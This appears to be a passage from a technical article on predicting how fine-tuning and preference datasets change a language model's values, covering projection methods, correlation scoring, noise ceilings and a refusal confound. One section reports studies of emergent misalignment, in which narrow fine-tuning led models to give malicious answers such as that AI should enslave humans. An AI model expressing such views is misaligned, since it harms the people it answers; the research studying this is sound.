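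*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* finds that the internal mechanism a model uses to express values unprompted only partly overlaps with the one it uses when a prompt asks for them. A vector extracted from instructed answers may therefore miss some of what fine-tuning changes. This matters because developers mostly care about what the assistant does when nobody has told it which value to show. Using example responses written by another model avoids the instruction, but a model may not represent a value the same way when it reads someone else's text as when it writes its own.

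### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. Let the value vector for candour be (0.6, 0.8) and the one for playfulness be (0.8, −0.6), both of length one. The dataset has three examples, with datapoint vectors (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−1, 1). The first example's projection on candour is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the others follow in the same way:

| Training example | Datapoint vector | Projection on candour | Projection on playfulness |
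|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Second | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Third | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Mean | (1, 0.67) | 1.13 | 0.40 |

The forecast is that candour will rise relative to playfulness. Two of the three examples push against playfulness, but its mean is positive because the second pushes strongly towards it.

The dataset's mean vector gives the same result without the individual projections. Its projection on candour is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 1.13, and its projection on playfulness is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40. This works for any dataset, because dot products distribute over sums:

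$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} u_d \cdot w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} u_d\right) \cdot w_i$$

The forecast therefore represents the whole dataset as one vector. Two datasets with the same mean get the same forecast, even if the example vectors point in similar directions in one dataset and in opposite directions in the other. How the responses are paired doesn't affect the forecast either, because the average of the differences equals the average activation on the chosen responses minus the average on the rejected ones.

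This also means a forecaster can estimate the mean from a sample. Sun, Conmy and Engels found that 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the full dataset. For Olmo's preference data, 1% would be about 2,600 pairs.

The shortcut fails if the researcher first scales each datapoint vector to length one, as cosine similarity does. Xiao and Aranguri use cosine similarity to rank individual examples. In the worked example, the mean cosine similarity is 0.48 for candour and −0.07 for playfulness. The average for playfulness turns negative because the second example no longer outweighs the other two. The choice between projection and cosine similarity depends on whether a longer datapoint vector indicates a stronger push during training, which is an open question.

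### Why an average might predict training

Training changes a model's parameters, whereas the forecast adds up directions in activation space. *Concept Influence* (2026), the paper that inspired the gradient method, connects the two through the chain rule. Let a(x) be the activation on some test input x, and let w · a(x) measure how strongly that activation expresses a value. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of a(x) with respect to the parameters, and J_d the corresponding matrix for training example d. A small training step on d, with step size η, changes the measure by approximately

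$$\Delta\big(w \cdot a(x)\big) \approx \eta\; w^{\top} J_x J_d^{\top}\,\big(-\nabla_a L(d)\big)$$

The last factor is the gradient version of the datapoint vector. The value vector w does not depend on the test input, which enters only through J_x. If the product of the two matrices were a multiple of the identity matrix, the right-hand side would be proportional to the projection w · u_d. In a real model, the product will stretch some directions and mix others, and it will differ between pairs of inputs. The forecast will work only if these distortions are mild, or at least average out over many examples and prompts.

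Given this approximation, the form of the DPO loss offers a reason to weight all the examples equally. Write m for the margin of a pair, meaning the gain of the chosen response minus the gain of the rejected one. The pair's contribution to a training step is then proportional to

$$\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

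Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so a first step on the whole dataset would follow a plain average of the pairs, as the forecast does.

The weights diverge as training continues. If βm has reached 2 for one pair and −2 for another, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the second pair counts about seven times as much as the first. Developers also train on small batches, so the model has already changed by the time it reaches most of the data. Pairs that agree with the dataset's main tendency will often have a positive margin before the model trains on them, and pairs that oppose it will often have a negative one. A plain average should therefore overstate the main tendency. This reasoning from the loss function doesn't establish how far the weights diverge in practice or how much accuracy the forecast loses.

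The argument is weaker for SFT. Summing the loss over all response tokens gives long responses more influence than short ones, but the mean activation ignores length. Responses that are improbable under the starting model also tend to produce larger gradients from the first step. Even if the average direction is right, the projection doesn't give the absolute size of the change, because it doesn't account for the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

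### Why a positive projection means little by itself

Sun, Conmy and Engels warn that value vectors may contain a large generic component with which many datasets align, so a positive projection may not mean that training will strengthen the value. For example, the responses that support a value might be more detailed or better organized than those that oppose it. The vector would then point partly towards detailed, well-organized answers. Most post-training data also pushes the model towards such answers, so almost any dataset would have a positive projection on the value vector.

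Suppose every value vector is the sum of a shared part g and a specific part s_i. If ū is the dataset's mean vector, the projection is

$$\bar u \cdot w_i = \bar u \cdot g + \bar u \cdot s_i$$

If the shared part adds 1.0 to every projection, a value with a specific projection of −0.4 has a total projection of +0.6. The value then appears to gain from the data, although the specific part of its vector indicates a loss. Its rank stays the same because the shared part adds 1.0 to every other value's projection too. Sun, Conmy and Engels therefore predict only the ranking. A ranking also suits Bradley-Terry scores, which can rise or fall only relative to one another.

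For the same reason, subtracting the average value vector from every value vector doesn't change the ranking. It can make the individual numbers easier to interpret, but it can't improve the forecast unless the forecaster then rescales the vectors.

The cancellation depends on all the value vectors containing the same amount of g. If supportive responses are much more detailed than unsupportive ones for "thoroughness" but only slightly more detailed for "humour", then a dataset of long answers will raise thoroughness in the ranking whatever else it contains. That may be correct for thoroughness, since detail is part of it, but for a value such as legal justice the same advantage would be an artefact of how the example responses were written. Sun, Conmy and Engels say their key assumption is that different values are comparable.

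A forecaster could instead keep the value fixed and compare datasets, because the generic part of one value vector is the same for every dataset. The forecaster would train the starting model on several datasets, record the projection and the actual change for each, and use the relationship between them to predict the effect of a new dataset. According to Sun, Conmy and Engels, Chen and colleagues compared datasets in this way. This method can predict the change in a single value, but it requires training the same model several times before the first forecast, which prediction was supposed to avoid. Datasets can also differ in how far they push along the generic direction, so the method does not remove the problem entirely.

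### Whether the directions survive training

A forecaster computes the value vectors in the starting model and uses them to predict the values of the trained one. If training rearranged the activation space so that the old direction for candour was no longer related to candour, the projection would be meaningless. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether such directions persist over a much longer period than any single stage of post-training.

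Researchers extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 points in the pre-training of Olmo-3-7B. They then added each vector to the activations of later versions of the model, including the finished assistant, and had a judge rate how strongly the answers showed the trait. The method first produced working vectors 0.22% of the way through pre-training. The directions may have formed even earlier, because before that point the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work. Vectors from very early in pre-training steered the finished assistant, though later ones generally had a stronger effect. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, but the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pre-training.

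The directions also moved. At the earliest usable point, a trait's vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its counterpart at the end of pre-training, an angle of about 73 degrees. The two are still far more similar than they would be by chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Most of the movement happened early in pre-training, with little towards the end.

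*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares directions across the later stages, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. The experimenters extracted a vector for valence (roughly, how positive or negative something is) separately from four versions of OLMo-2-32B: the base model and the models after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training. The cosine similarity between any two vectors was at least 0.995, so the direction hardly moved. But valence is a single, very broad distinction, and directions for more specific values could move more.

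Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a partial exception when they repeated their study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. Most of the early vectors still affected the finished assistant, but vectors for evil taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect. This is less of a concern for forecasting, because a forecaster would take the vectors much later, just before the training in question.

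A change in how strongly the model responds to a direction would be harder to detect. In Olmo, DPO reduced the effect of some trait vectors more than the other training stages did, though the vectors continued to work. The same push along a direction can therefore produce less of the behaviour after training. If the response weakens more for some values than for others, the ranking of the projections can be wrong even when every value vector still points in the right direction.

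## Scoring a prediction and finding what inflates the score

After ranking the values by projection, a forecaster scores the ranking by comparing it with the changes that training produced. In their workshop paper on Olmo-3-7B, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the value changes during DPO with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be perfect. Most of those changes came from the model becoming less ready to refuse, so they concluded that their method had probably detected little besides that.

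### Spearman correlation

To compute a Spearman correlation, a researcher converts both lists of numbers to ranks and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Tied values each receive the average of the ranks they occupy. If there are no ties, and d_i is the difference between the predicted and actual ranks of value i, the correlation for n values is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

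Suppose a forecaster ranks five values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, so their squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The forecast puts eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order. With so few values this could be luck, since a random ranking scores 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. For long lists of values whose scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.741 means the forecast orders about 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

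Sun, Conmy and Engels score the predicted changes, not the predicted final ranking. Predicting the final ranking would be too easy, because repeating the starting ranking would score well whenever training changed little.

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the predicted and actual changes, so a prediction can get a perfect score while being wrong about their size. *TRACE* (2026) uses Spearman correlation because it predicts the difficulty of tasks to allocate compute during reinforcement learning, where only relative difficulty matters. The order may also be enough for a developer deciding which values to inspect first, but a developer deciding whether a dataset is safe to use also needs to know how large the changes will be. Sun, Conmy and Engels acknowledge that their method did not predict how overtly misaligned some of their models would become.

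The score also doesn't measure whether all the values rose or fell together, because adding the same amount to every change doesn't affect their ranks. This isn't a problem for Bradley-Terry scores, which are relative, but it matters for measures with a fixed zero point, such as how often a model acts on a value. If training made a model follow every value less often, a forecaster who expected every value to rise could still score a perfect 1 by ranking the changes correctly.

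The measured size of an effect can change a lot with little effect on the ranks. Liu and colleagues compared four formulas for measuring how training on one value affects adherence to another. Results from the other three formulas each correlated at least 0.96 with those from their preferred formula. Yet across the four, the average size of the effect on untrained values ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and the largest fall ranged from −0.70 to −6.20.

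A high correlation can hide a serious mistake about a single value. If a forecast ranked 265 values perfectly, except that it put the value with the largest rise in last place, its correlation would still be 0.98. Researchers can catch such errors with additional measures. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which compares the values in a response with those of a user, also checks whether the top one, two or three values in the two lists overlap. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how much weight each value receives.

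A small error can move a value many places if it is near the middle of a ranking. *Whose Values?* (2025) compares ratings of 19 values in social media posts, and many of the ratings are zero. A change of one point can therefore move a value past many others, so the paper calls Spearman correlation a very conservative measure and also reports the mean absolute error. A similar problem arises when ranking changes in 265 values. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of 0.02 would move a value near the middle by about ten places, but one near either end by only one or two.

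Using Pearson correlation on the original numbers instead of Spearman might make little difference. *Whose Values?* reports similar results with both. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tests predictions of how language models behave, found that switching to Spearman changed no method's average score by more than 0.05.

### Ranking values or ranking datasets

Sun, Conmy and Engels ranked many values for one dataset, while Chen and colleagues ranked many datasets by their effect on one trait. In a table with a row for each dataset and a column for each value, the first design scores a forecast along a row and the second down a column.

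The first design works on a new dataset without any earlier training runs, and it covers values nobody had thought to worry about. It can show that a dataset favours playfulness over candour, but not that playfulness will increase in absolute terms.

The second design avoids comparing values with one another, but it needs earlier training runs on known datasets. It can show which of several datasets will make a model most sycophantic, and roughly by how much, but it does not cover other traits.

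A different shortcut can inflate the score in each design. If every post-training dataset made models more thorough and less playful, a forecaster who always predicted this would do well in every row without looking at the data. The same prediction would fail in every column, because it would never vary between datasets. In the second design, datasets may differ mainly in how strongly they change a model. A forecaster could then rank them correctly on any trait by measuring how far each dataset's responses differ from the model's own.

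A fair test of the first design should therefore include a generic forecast, such as the average change that other datasets produced. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the average behaviour across models had a mean correlation of 0.61 with a model's measured behaviour on tests of traits such as sycophancy. This was 76% of the estimated maximum, although the average contains nothing specific to that model. Value changes may be just as generic. When Liu and colleagues repeated their single-value training with different models and methods, the resulting patterns of change correlated with each other at 0.76 on average.

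The second design usually has the weakness of a small number of cases. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) has the same problem, with models instead of datasets. The experimenters correlated properties of several models with a measure of harmful misalignment in three training environments, then recomputed each correlation leaving out one model at a time. The correlation with model size kept its sign within each environment, but one large model, LLaMA-13B, strongly influenced it. The correlation with sycophancy was robust in only one of the three environments. Anyone who has trained a model on six or seven datasets could run the same check by leaving out one dataset at a time.

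### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect forecast would not score 1, because the measured changes contain noise. A different selection of queries would have given somewhat different Bradley-Terry scores. The error in a change is also larger than in either score, because it combines the errors from before and after training.

Let T be the variance of the true changes across values, and N the variance of the errors in the measured changes. If the errors are unrelated to the true changes, a forecast that knew every true change would have an expected correlation of about

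$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{T}{T+N}}$$

This is the noise ceiling. The formula is for Pearson correlation, but Spearman correlation usually behaves similarly. Suppose the scores before and after training each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise variance is N = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is T = 0.04 and the ceiling is 0.82. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, the ceiling falls to 0.58. A correlation of 0.5 would be modest in the first case but close to the best possible in the second. When training hardly changes a model's values, even a perfect forecast of the true changes would therefore correlate only weakly with the measured ones.

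Researchers can estimate N with a bootstrap. They resample the queries with replacement, refit the scores, and repeat this many times to see how much the results vary. Sun, Conmy and Engels estimate the highest possible correlation for each training run from how stable their evaluations are under bootstrapping.

A simple bootstrap can overestimate the ceiling, because the resampled changes scatter around the measured changes, which are already noisy. In the first example above, the correlation between the two would be about 0.87, while the true ceiling is 0.82. Bootstrapping also misses errors that every sample shares, such as a consistent bias in the judge.

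Liu and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.89 for symmetric predictions, which are the same in both directions between two values. They predict how training on value A affects adherence to value B from the similarity between the two values' vectors. That similarity is symmetric, but the effects may not be. Training on candour might reduce kindness a good deal, while training on kindness hardly affects candour. To find out how much this limits accuracy, Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in the two directions and correlated the averages with the original effects. The correlation was 0.89, so a symmetric prediction could in principle do very well. This figure can't serve as a noise ceiling, because each average includes the measurement it is compared with, along with that measurement's error.

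### The refusal confound

Some values in Zhang and colleagues' original evaluation are closely tied to refusing. When a query tests "intellectual property rights", for example, the response that most favours the value may be a refusal. Sun, Conmy and Engels define a value's refusal score as the fraction of its highest-rated example responses (position 6 in the rubrics) that a language model classifies as refusals. A score of 0.9 means that favouring the value as strongly as possible usually requires refusing.

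They then correlated the refusal scores with the value scores of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. The correlations were strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. This fits Hua and colleagues' observation that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks "copyright respect" and "political sensitivity" very high, while Grok 4 does not. A seemingly detailed profile of a model's character may mostly reflect how often the model refuses.

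Refusals have affected other evaluations too. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia to test whether models take consistent positions when a question about a controversial topic is framed in two opposing ways. It found systematic trade-offs between refusing and expressing values.

The same confound can inflate a forecast's score. Suppose that, ignoring sign, the refusal scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the predicted changes and 0.8 with the actual changes. If the forecast gets the direction right, the predicted and actual changes will have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if they have nothing else in common.

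A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for refusal. With p for the predicted changes, a for the actual changes and r for the refusal scores, it is

$$\rho_{pa\cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{pa}-\rho_{pr}\,\rho_{ar}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{pr}^2)(1-\rho_{ar}^2)}}$$

If the forecast in the example had an overall correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, the partial correlation would be only 0.08.

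Sun, Conmy and Engels instead report the correlation between refusal scores and actual changes alongside their methods' results, as a comparison rather than a rival prediction. A value's refusal score is a fixed property of the evaluation, so it is the same whether a dataset teaches a model to refuse more or to refuse less. Someone who knows only the refusal scores can expect the values with high scores to move together, but can't tell whether they will rise or fall. The sign of the correlation is known only after training, whereas a forecast has to include a direction beforehand. Sun, Conmy and Engels consider it an advantage that their methods could often predict the direction.

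In some runs, their predictions also matched the actual changes more closely than the refusal scores did. They take this as evidence that the methods sometimes predict more than a change in refusal. It is some evidence, but the refusal score only roughly measures how closely a value relates to safety. Two values might both have a refusal score of zero although one usually calls for warnings and the other does not. The value vectors could capture such differences, so a forecast might beat the refusal scores and still reflect only a general shift towards or away from caution.

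### An evaluation without refusals

Sun, Conmy and Engels revised the evaluation to reduce the confound. They changed the instructions for generating queries so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse the resulting queries, and had the example responses written without refusals. Every value in the revised evaluation therefore has a refusal score of zero.

The value changes on the revised evaluation still correlated with the refusal scores from the original one, but less strongly. So values that would lead a model to refuse a dangerous request tend to change together even when the request is harmless and no example response refuses. Sun, Conmy and Engels infer that these values share an underlying safety factor and that refusal is only its most visible part. A model that becomes less cautious may refuse less often, give fewer warnings, and ask fewer questions about a user's circumstances.

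The revised evaluation uses generally safer queries, so it shows less about how a model handles the requests that worry developers most. The models that generated the two evaluations may also have interpreted the same value differently, so a different result on the revised version may not be due to refusals. Sun, Conmy and Engels use both evaluations. If a forecast does well only on the original, it has probably predicted a change in refusal. Even a forecast that does well on both may have predicted only a change in caution.

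### Why 265 values are not 265 tests

The value vectors show how closely the values are related. Sun, Conmy and Engels analysed them with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first two directions accounted for much of the variance, though less in the revised evaluation. In the two models they plotted, one direction separated safe values from unsafe ones, and a perpendicular direction separated values about emotion from values about logic.

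If two components captured all the variation, each value vector would equal the average vector w̄ plus some amount of each component, e₁ and e₂. A dataset with mean vector ū would then have the projection

$$\bar u\cdot w_i = \bar u\cdot\bar w + a_i\,(\bar u\cdot e_1) + b_i\,(\bar u\cdot e_2)$$

where a_i and b_i are the amounts for value i. The first term is the same for every value and doesn't affect the ranking. The dataset influences the ranking only through two numbers, its projections on e₁ and e₂. Doubling both numbers also leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the dataset's direction in the plane of the two components matters. A forecast for 265 values would then amount to a single angle.

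Real value vectors also vary in other ways, but this variation may contribute little to the forecasts. When Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the top components, their predictions were sometimes slightly better than with the full vectors. They suggest that their methods may work because of the simpler underlying factor.

Because the values overlap, a high correlation is weaker evidence of skill. If 265 values moved independently, a forecast with no skill would score above 0.12 or below −0.12 only about 5% of the time. If they moved in ten groups, those limits would be about 0.65 and −0.65, and a correlation of 0.741 would only just exceed them. If a single factor determined both the predicted and the actual changes, the correlation would always be close to 1 or −1, and guessing the direction at random would give a near-perfect forecast half the time.

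The number of different datasets is therefore more informative than the number of values. A forecaster guessing at random would get the direction right for all of ten unrelated datasets about once in a thousand attempts. But datasets can also be related. Sun, Conmy and Engels examined three narrow datasets, on finance, medicine and sports, that are known to cause broad misalignment. In the plane of the first two components, all three shifted models in essentially the same direction, and the trained models had similar value rankings. Correct forecasts for all three are therefore little more evidence of skill than a correct forecast for one. Likewise, if most datasets in a test make models less safe, a forecaster can do well by always predicting less safety.

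One can check for this by comparing each forecast with the changes that a different dataset produced. If the mismatched pairs score as well as the matched ones, the forecasts contain little information about particular datasets.

The same caution applies to the generalization matrix of Liu and colleagues, which records how training on each of 49 values affects each of 66 tested values. It has 3,234 cells, or 3,185 without those where the trained and tested values are the same. All the cells in a row come from one training run, so if that run made the model unusually cautious, the whole row would shift. All the cells in a column share the same test scenarios and the same starting score. A bootstrap that resampled single cells would treat them as independent and make the intervals too narrow. Resampling entire training runs and tested values would give more realistic intervals.

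Liu and colleagues use the Mantel test to compare how two models represent 266 values. The two models' similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.82. To find how high a correlation could arise by chance, a researcher shuffles the value labels in one matrix and recomputes the correlation many times. Each value's row and column move together, which preserves the dependence between cells that share a value. Each matrix contains 35,245 distinct pairs, but the shuffling treats the 266 values as the units.

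## Predictions for whole fine-tuning and preference datasets

Sun, Conmy and Engels tested their forecasts on about a dozen training runs, most of which start from a version of Olmo-3-7B. Three runs are stages in Olmo's own development: Think SFT, Instruct SFT and DPO. The researchers also ran SFT on WildChat and DPO on each half of HH-RLHF, starting each run from Olmo after Instruct SFT. The two halves, HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless, contain pairs of responses compared for helpfulness and harm, respectively. The remaining runs used narrow data: buggy code for Olmo, three sets of harmful advice for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a dataset labelled "Female" for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Every run changed the model's values noticeably, even when the data covered a single topic or looked benign.

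| Starting model | Training data | Safety-related values |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo base model | Reasoning examples (Think SFT) | Rose |
| Olmo after Think SFT | Assistant responses (Instruct SFT) | Rose |
| Olmo after Instruct SFT | WildChat | Rose |
| Olmo after Instruct SFT | Olmo's preference data | Fell |
| Olmo after Instruct SFT | 16,000 of those pairs with the labels flipped | Rose |
| Olmo after Instruct SFT | HH-Helpful | Fell |
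| Olmo after Instruct SFT | HH-Harmless | Fell |
| Olmo | Buggy code | Some fell |
| Llama 8B | Harmful advice on medicine, finance or sports | Fell |

Because the shifts go both ways, a forecaster who always predicted less caution would be wrong about many of these runs.

### How the three methods compared

Predicted and actual changes were positively correlated for most combinations of method and training run, on both the original evaluation and the version without refusals. Differences between activations were the most consistent method. They did better than text embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. Gradients were not the best method for either.

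The success of embeddings is evidence against the idea that a forecaster must look inside the model. Sun, Conmy and Engels suggest that embeddings do well when the text's meaning conveys the values. For ordinary SFT data, then, it may be enough to compare the content of the dataset's responses with the content of those the starting model would have given. DPO pairs are harder for embeddings, perhaps because both responses answer the same prompt, often with similar content. Subtracting one embedding from the other may leave little besides small differences in wording.

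Predictions failed for Think SFT, Instruct SFT and HH-Harmless, a large share of a small test. If the three harmful-advice runs count as one, for reasons given below, the table contains nine shifts. Even if the forecasts got the direction right in all six of the others, someone guessing "up" or "down" at random would do as well about a quarter of the time. This count is crude, since it ignores how well each forecast ordered the values. But many of the values move together with refusal, so much of a forecast's score depends on getting that one direction right. The correlation of 0.741 that Sun and colleagues reported for Olmo's DPO stage is impressive if the 265 values are treated as separate predictions, but much less so if they amount to one correct prediction about caution.

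Forecasts from 1% of a dataset closely matched forecasts from all of it. Sun, Conmy and Engels take this as a sign that the values were spread thinly through the data and that an average could capture them. But the match is partly explained by sample size. If projections on some value vary between examples with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 2,600 randomly chosen pairs has a standard error of only about 0.02. A sample that size will reproduce the forecast unless the values' mean projections are very close together. The match does not show that training on 1% of the data would change the model as much as training on all of it.

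### Narrow data and emergent misalignment

The buggy-code run is the best evidence for using activations. Training on buggy code lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values, although the data contains only programming. Embeddings represented the data as ordinary coding text and did not predict the shift, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with it. Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude that a good method should use the model's own priors, meaning what the model already associates with such code. However, this is a single dataset, and a method that simply predicted "less safe" would also have scored well on it.

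The run resembles a well-known experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where every response contained a security vulnerability without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of harmless questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This effect, in which training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour across unrelated ones, is called emergent misalignment.

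A forecast would have to account for the controls in this experiment. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about vulnerabilities. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its responses. Comparing each response in the dataset with the one the starting model would naturally give might predict this result. When a user asks for ordinary code, the starting model would write something secure, so the difference between the dataset's insecure response and its own should point towards carelessness or malice. When a user asks for a vulnerability, the starting model might well supply one, so the difference would be small. This would work only if the starting model represents insecure code differently from secure code.

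The "evil numbers" dataset is a harder case because it contains no opinions for a reader to count. To make it, Betley and colleagues told a language model to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction. The data often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on it became misaligned too, but training on numbers written without the instruction, or under an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

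The Llama models were fine-tuned on advice, which is closer to ordinary text. The three datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, and Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning on them led to misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. Sun, Conmy and Engels found that all three datasets lie in nearly the same direction among Llama's value vectors, and that the models trained on them had similar value rankings. The forecast was therefore right that the datasets would have similar effects.

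*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that subject matter made little difference, and it tested a wider range of subjects. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user queries in each of eight fields, from law to car maintenance, and answered each one correctly, with an obvious mistake or with a subtle one. Training on incorrect answers caused a similar degree of misalignment whichever field they came from, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones. All the incorrect datasets also caused more misalignment than insecure code did, which the paper attributes to how the advice was generated rather than to anything about code. A shared way of writing bad advice could also partly explain the common direction in the Llama result, since one research team introduced all three of the harmful-advice datasets.

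Emergent misalignment also exposes a limit of forecasts that mostly separate safe values from unsafe ones. Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with "jailbroken" models, which were trained on other data to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. A developer would want to know which behavior to expect, and a single position on a scale from safe to unsafe can't distinguish the two.

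The other limit is that the projection gives one forecast per value, whatever the question looks like, while the misalignment caused by narrow data can vary with the question's format. Insecure code led to misalignment more often when the experimenters asked for answers as a Python string or JSON, and misalignment from evil numbers was strongest when the question resembled the number tasks. For narrow data, the forecast may therefore be right about the prose questions in the evaluation and wrong about the coding sessions in which people use the model, or the reverse.

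### Comparing with the wrong response

In all three failures, the datapoint vector compares the dataset's response with something other than what training moves the model away from.

For Think SFT, the natural responses came from a base model, which may not answer the prompt at all. Instruct SFT began from a model trained to reason at length, and its natural responses may have differed from the dataset's more in format than in values. Either stage may also have changed the model so much that its earlier responses were irrelevant. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the failures. To confirm them, someone would have to predict in advance which SFT runs the method will fail on.

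For HH-Harmless, the forecast predicted that training would make Olmo safer, because the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. But both are far less safe than the responses Olmo gives naturally, and training made the model less safe.

A toy model shows how this can happen even though DPO does exactly what its loss asks. Let the model have just three possible responses to a prompt, and one adjustable number z for each, with probabilities

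$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

The normalizing sum cancels when DPO compares the two responses, because log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) = z_w − z_l. Training therefore raises z for the chosen response and lowers it by the same amount for the rejected one. It leaves the natural response's number alone. Take the safety scores from the earlier example, 8 for the natural response, 3 for the chosen one and 1 for the rejected one, and suppose that training raises z_w by 2 and lowers z_l by 2:

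| Response | Safety | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8 | 0.90 | 0.705 |
| Chosen | 3 | 0.05 | 0.289 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average safety | | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Training has nearly eliminated the worst response. But it has also made a mediocre response almost six times as likely, and most of the added probability came from the good response. The forecast of 3 − 1 = +2 has the wrong sign.

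The first steps of training make this toy model slightly safer, and its average peaks at about 7.41. At first the chosen response gains about as much probability as the rejected one loses. The average starts to fall once the chosen response is about one and a half times as likely as the rejected one, because more of the probability that the chosen response gains then comes from the natural response. At that point the rejected response still has more than four fifths of its original probability. So an argument that is correct about the first update, such as the one that justifies a plain average over pairs, can be wrong about the finished model.

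The outcome also depends on how often the starting model already gives the rejected response. If the probabilities begin at 0.50 for the natural response, 0.05 for the chosen one and 0.45 for the rejected one, the same training raises average safety from 4.6 to 5.6. The forecast, which is unchanged because the pair is the same, now has the right sign. A real model can't adjust each response separately, since its parameters affect many responses at once, but the outcome still depends on where the chosen response's extra probability comes from.

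A forecaster could subtract the natural response instead of the rejected one, but in the example this gives 3 − 8 = −5, which has the right sign for the first model and the wrong sign for the second. It also ignores the rejected response, even though DPO is defined by the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Combining the two differences would require deciding how much weight to give each. Sun, Conmy and Engels report that variations on their method work better in some cases, but to benefit from this, a forecaster needs a rule for choosing the variation before the training run.

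### Flipped labels and divided datasets

DPO on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, and then on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, gives an unusually clean comparison. If the forecast for the original pairs is the list p, the forecast for the flipped pairs is −p. If training were equally symmetric, it would change the values by some list a in one case and by −a in the other. The two forecasts would then get the same score, because reversing both lists leaves their correlation as it was:

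$$\rho(-p,\,-a) = \rho(p,\,a)$$

Any difference between the scores must therefore come from the training or the measurement.

Training on flipped labels raised the values associated with refusal, and the readiness to refuse described the changes well. The original labels produced smaller changes that were harder to predict. Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude that it is easier to teach this model to be safer than to reverse what it has already learned, since Instruct SFT had just made it more cautious. *Value Drifts* reports a similar result for opinions, with DPO moving a model much less when the labels opposed the stance it already favoured.

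Smaller changes also have a lower noise ceiling, because measurement error makes up a larger share of the measured change. Some of the lost accuracy on the original labels may come from this error. Comparing each score with the noise ceiling for its own run would help separate this effect from a real weakness of the method.

Training on all 260,000 pairs in the preference dataset changed the values more than training on 16,000 did. The forecast can't reflect this either, because the average over a representative 16,000 pairs is nearly the same vector as the average over the full dataset, no matter how much longer the training lasts.

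Sun, Conmy and Engels also split datasets in two by whether the examples agreed with the overall change in values. SFT on only the "safer" half of WildChat made Olmo safer than SFT on all of WildChat, despite using fewer examples. Similarly, DPO on only the "less safe" half of HH-Helpful made it even less safe than DPO on the full dataset. Both results would be expected if the examples in a dataset partly cancel out and the model learns something like their average.

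When models were trained on the opposing halves, the changes were less pronounced and the predictions were worse. "Opposing" here means only the less aligned half of the examples, so whether this result counts against averaging depends on that half's mean projection on the value. For example, if the aligned half has a mean of 1.0 and the opposing half has a mean of −0.6, the full dataset has a mean of 0.2. Training on the opposing half alone should then change the value more than training on the full dataset does, and in the other direction, so weak changes would contradict the prediction. But if the opposing half has a mean of −0.1, averaging predicts weak changes.

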